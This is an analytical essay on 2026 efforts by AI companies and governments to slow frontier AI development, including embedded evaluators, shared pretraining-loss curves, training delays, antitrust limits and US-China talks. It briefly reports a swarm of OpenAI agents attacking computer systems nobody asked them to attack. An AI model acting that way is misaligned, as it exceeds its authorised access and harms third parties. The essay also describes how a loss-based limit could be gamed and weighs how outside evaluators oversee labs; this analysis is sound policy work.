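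The companies made these pauses to fix problems. A company with no rivals would have done the same, and would have resumed once the problems were fixed, whatever anyone else did. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that they were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

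The accidents may still have helped start the exchange that followed, much as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have prompted the concessions of 1963. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it.

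### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and speed, and finally governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

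This was close to an opening move under GRIT, since Anthropic announced it in advance as part of a larger plan and did not make it conditional. But Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other companies, whereas Osgood would have left the form of the reply open.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promised to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would also monitor figures such as how Anthropic divides its computing power. The first substantial result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), they estimated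 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that information had been redacted, and describe in general terms what was missing.

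The result is only partly encouraging for a handover. Anthropic gave outsiders access, and they published a finding that its critics could use. But anyone else has to take METR's word for most of the evidence. The hidden material was whatever would help a competitor, and a foreign government would be a competitor. Partners would want their own inspectors to see that material, and a Leader would resist this until it was nearly ready to share its methods anyway.

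Rival companies had shown some sympathy even before Amodei's pledge. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay important. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Neither man's statement required OpenAI to hold anything back.

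The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump, followed on 29 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. On 3 December the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

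Six companies accepted the same deadline, which is a larger response than Anthropic could have expected from a single pledge, though the president's involvement may explain more of it than Anthropic's example does. The obligation is also looser, because an auditor hired by the company may visit occasionally and see what the company chooses to show, while Amodei's evaluators are supposed to work there continuously. The auditors are also due before the minimum standards are.

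### An exchange of loss curves

The clearest case of one company answering another began on 22 November, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The post linked its call for these measures to Amodei's September essay, so OpenAI's move was partly a reply to Amodei.

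Anthropic replied 12 days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which noted that labs rarely share such data and published Anthropic's own curve, "responding in kind". The two companies had not bargained with each other in public, and they cannot take back the curves they published.

The disclosure was also useful to outsiders. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's data on 13 models to find that the loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, a sevenfold acceleration. A government could learn a good deal about how quickly a rival was moving from a graph of data like this. It might also be alarmed and decide to race.

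But Pachocki had proposed going beyond disclosure, with common limits on loss and other measures that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to the proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, new transformative abilities should appear once the figure reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. A model series would have taken about 11 months to pass through that range at the rate before February, but would take less than seven weeks at the recent rate, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit within it.

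Anthropic responded with its own graph but did not adopt the limit. Kaplan was eager to work on shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains two of Anthropic's concerns. Labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards models for success, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain.

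Even comparing two companies is difficult. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second model's loss per token will be 23% lower.

A company could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work with the AI Futures Project, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its score would be infinitely bad because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also note that Pachocki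 named nobody to judge disputes. They still support the proposal and think a third party could fairly easily prepare a common test for every company.

Their more serious worry is that a cap on training would leave companies free to keep discovering better methods. Unused methods would accumulate, and a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. The same problem would arise if a Leader stopped training new models as an early step in a handover but kept its researchers at work. Its public models would stop improving while the value of going alone continued to rise.

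### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, called for laws requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggested. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the wait would apply after Anthropic trained any model that "advances the frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic, though Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait.

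Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 others were joining them from the teams that build the models.

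The waiting period is an offer in Osgood's sense, because it imposes a burden that a company acting alone would prefer to avoid, and Amodei presented it as a first step towards a rule for everyone. The training delay is harder to classify. Its main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and even a company that cared only about keeping its lead would want to protect the weights. Anthropic also disclosed the delay after it had begun, so rivals could not watch the company make a promise and then keep it.

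One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an insider would expose a false one. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by confirming that no pretraining took place during the pause, and this may turn out to be their most useful job.

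*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much delay these measures would cause. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A 14-day wait would put off the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it applied throughout. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, perhaps slightly more.

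The training delay achieves so little because other research continues and the delay happens only once. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

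Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". If the ratio in Gould and Bostock's 60-day case held for longer waits, gaining one extra year would require waiting nearly six months per model. All of these figures come from one model, which has wide uncertainty and was built by people who want a much longer slowdown, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. The figures are useful mainly for comparing the measures. In the basic six-month time budget, a two-month delay would add a third to the available time, while a delay of two or three days would add less than 2%.

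They also complicate Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If research carries on and the delay costs only days of progress, Anthropic has delayed a product more than it has given up its position in the race. Anthropic's shares, listed since 19 November, also closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, as Ortutay reported. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise makes it hard to present the delay as a painful sacrifice.

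### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law is one reason so many of these moves were unilateral. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competing AI companies agreed to train weaker models or release them later, customers would get a worse product than they would under competition, and a court might find the agreement illegal even if its purpose was safety. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

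A company may legally slow down on its own, and a rival may follow, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. Kaplan described Pachocki's limits as something labs could "individually" adopt, which is legally safer. But GRIT also calls for a public invitation to respond, and that can be risky between competitors. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Asking rivals to accept a safety limit is very different from asking them to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer a vague invitation.

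Companies therefore find it easiest to exchange the steps that reveal least about their intentions. They can each publish a graph without an agreement, but competition law makes it difficult for them to promise a limit that binds only if the others accept it. Amodei's proposed law would avoid this problem by making the limits compulsory. Governments arranging a handover between them could likewise use treaties and legislation to authorise agreements that their companies may not make privately.

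### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took the smallest kind of step in September, when they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Voice of America found no agreement on this in the written statements from the talks.

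Each government had given the other two friendly responses in three months. Neither had given anything up, and each could describe the result differently because they had not written down the same promise. A working incident channel would be a modest improvement because each side could begin to learn how candid the other was.

Meanwhile the United States made a far more consequential move in the opposite direction. From 19 November, a US rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to talk about nuclear risks. Chinese labs had been renting these chips abroad because they could not import them. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the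 time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This broke Osgood's principle against mixing threats with concessions, and the threat was much larger than the concession. A government that was offered an incident hotline but might see its laboratories' pace cut in half would reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to stay ahead. By holding China back, the rule also makes going alone more attractive to an American Leader.

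The rule could serve as the kind of leverage that Salib recommended. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", but restrictions on chips could become something to trade. Lifting one would be a substantial concession by the United States, and China could easily check it, since its companies would know at once whether they could rent the chips. The United States could also reverse it, which suits an early step. But the rule provides leverage only if Washington is willing to lift it, and in early December Congress was considering stricter controls.

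### A pause as a signal to China

The AI Futures Project would begin with a much larger concession. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

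The proposal opens with a unilateral move, as GRIT does, and includes a fallback if nobody responds, but Osgood advised against starting with so large a step. Kydd's theory suggests that a large step might work better than a small gesture, because a government that meant to win the race would be unlikely to stop in the middle of it. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese labs kept working at full speed, a three-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of such a lead, which would be a serious loss but not a ruinous one.

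Beijing would first have to believe that the pause was real. It might see fewer new American models and less use of data centres, but research on better methods could continue without affecting either. It might also attribute the pause to accidents or public pressure, as Washington attributed Khrushchev's troop cuts to economic need. That misreading is more likely because American companies have already stopped several times in the past few months for repairs unrelated to China. A government that wanted its pause to count as an offer would have to announce the date and purpose beforehand and let Chinese inspectors confirm that the work had stopped.

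Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Lifland replies that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States cannot do it just by slowing down until its lead is gone. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to control very advanced AI. A modest domestic slowdown might be enough if the work takes a year or two, and China's response would then matter less. If it takes a decade, a first move by any company will achieve little unless it eventually leads China to take part.

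### An early sequence or a convenient one

The companies' moves look somewhat like the start of a reciprocal series. Employees first asked for coordination, then Anthropic invited evaluators in, OpenAI published data and cited Anthropic's essay, and Anthropic responded with data of its own. The steps went from words to access and then to restraint in about five months, whereas the Cold War rivals often took longer to make much smaller exchanges.

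In Amodei's account of a "race to the top", AI companies respond to a rival's safety practices because they compete for the same engineers. Anthropic adopts a practice, attracts recruits who like it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could spread good practices even among firms that distrust each other's motives. States lack this incentive to copy a rival's concessions, since few officials would move to another country because its inspections were better.

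Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company at the front of the field draws others into a race for more powerful AI as well as one for better safety, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best current standards are badly inadequate. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety went further, according to Nolan, and declared shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut that the company was not a safe AI lab.

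Most of the moves suit companies that are already ahead. Better security protects their models from theft, industry-wide rules would bind their rivals, and export controls hold back their Chinese competitors. The moves may still be sincere, but a purely selfish company in the lead could have made most of them too. The waiting period and the transfer of staff are better evidence of sincerity, because they take effort away from building the next model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's publication of its loss curve also came "at a real cost to itself".

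One reader discussing the training delay expected Amodei to keep such promises for now, because breaking them would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for very little gain, but did not expect the same in the last few months before superintelligence. This is the last-step problem again, and six months of good conduct cannot rule out a broken promise at the end.

The companies also had an easier task than a Leader and its Partners would have. They work under one government that can turn a voluntary practice into law, and none had to strengthen a rival in any lasting way. No move so far has transferred control of a frontier project. METR can report what it finds at Anthropic but cannot stop a training run, and the Accord's auditors will not have copies of any model's weights. China has gained a channel for hearing about accidents, but it has no vote on whether the United States should build the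 systems that might cause them.
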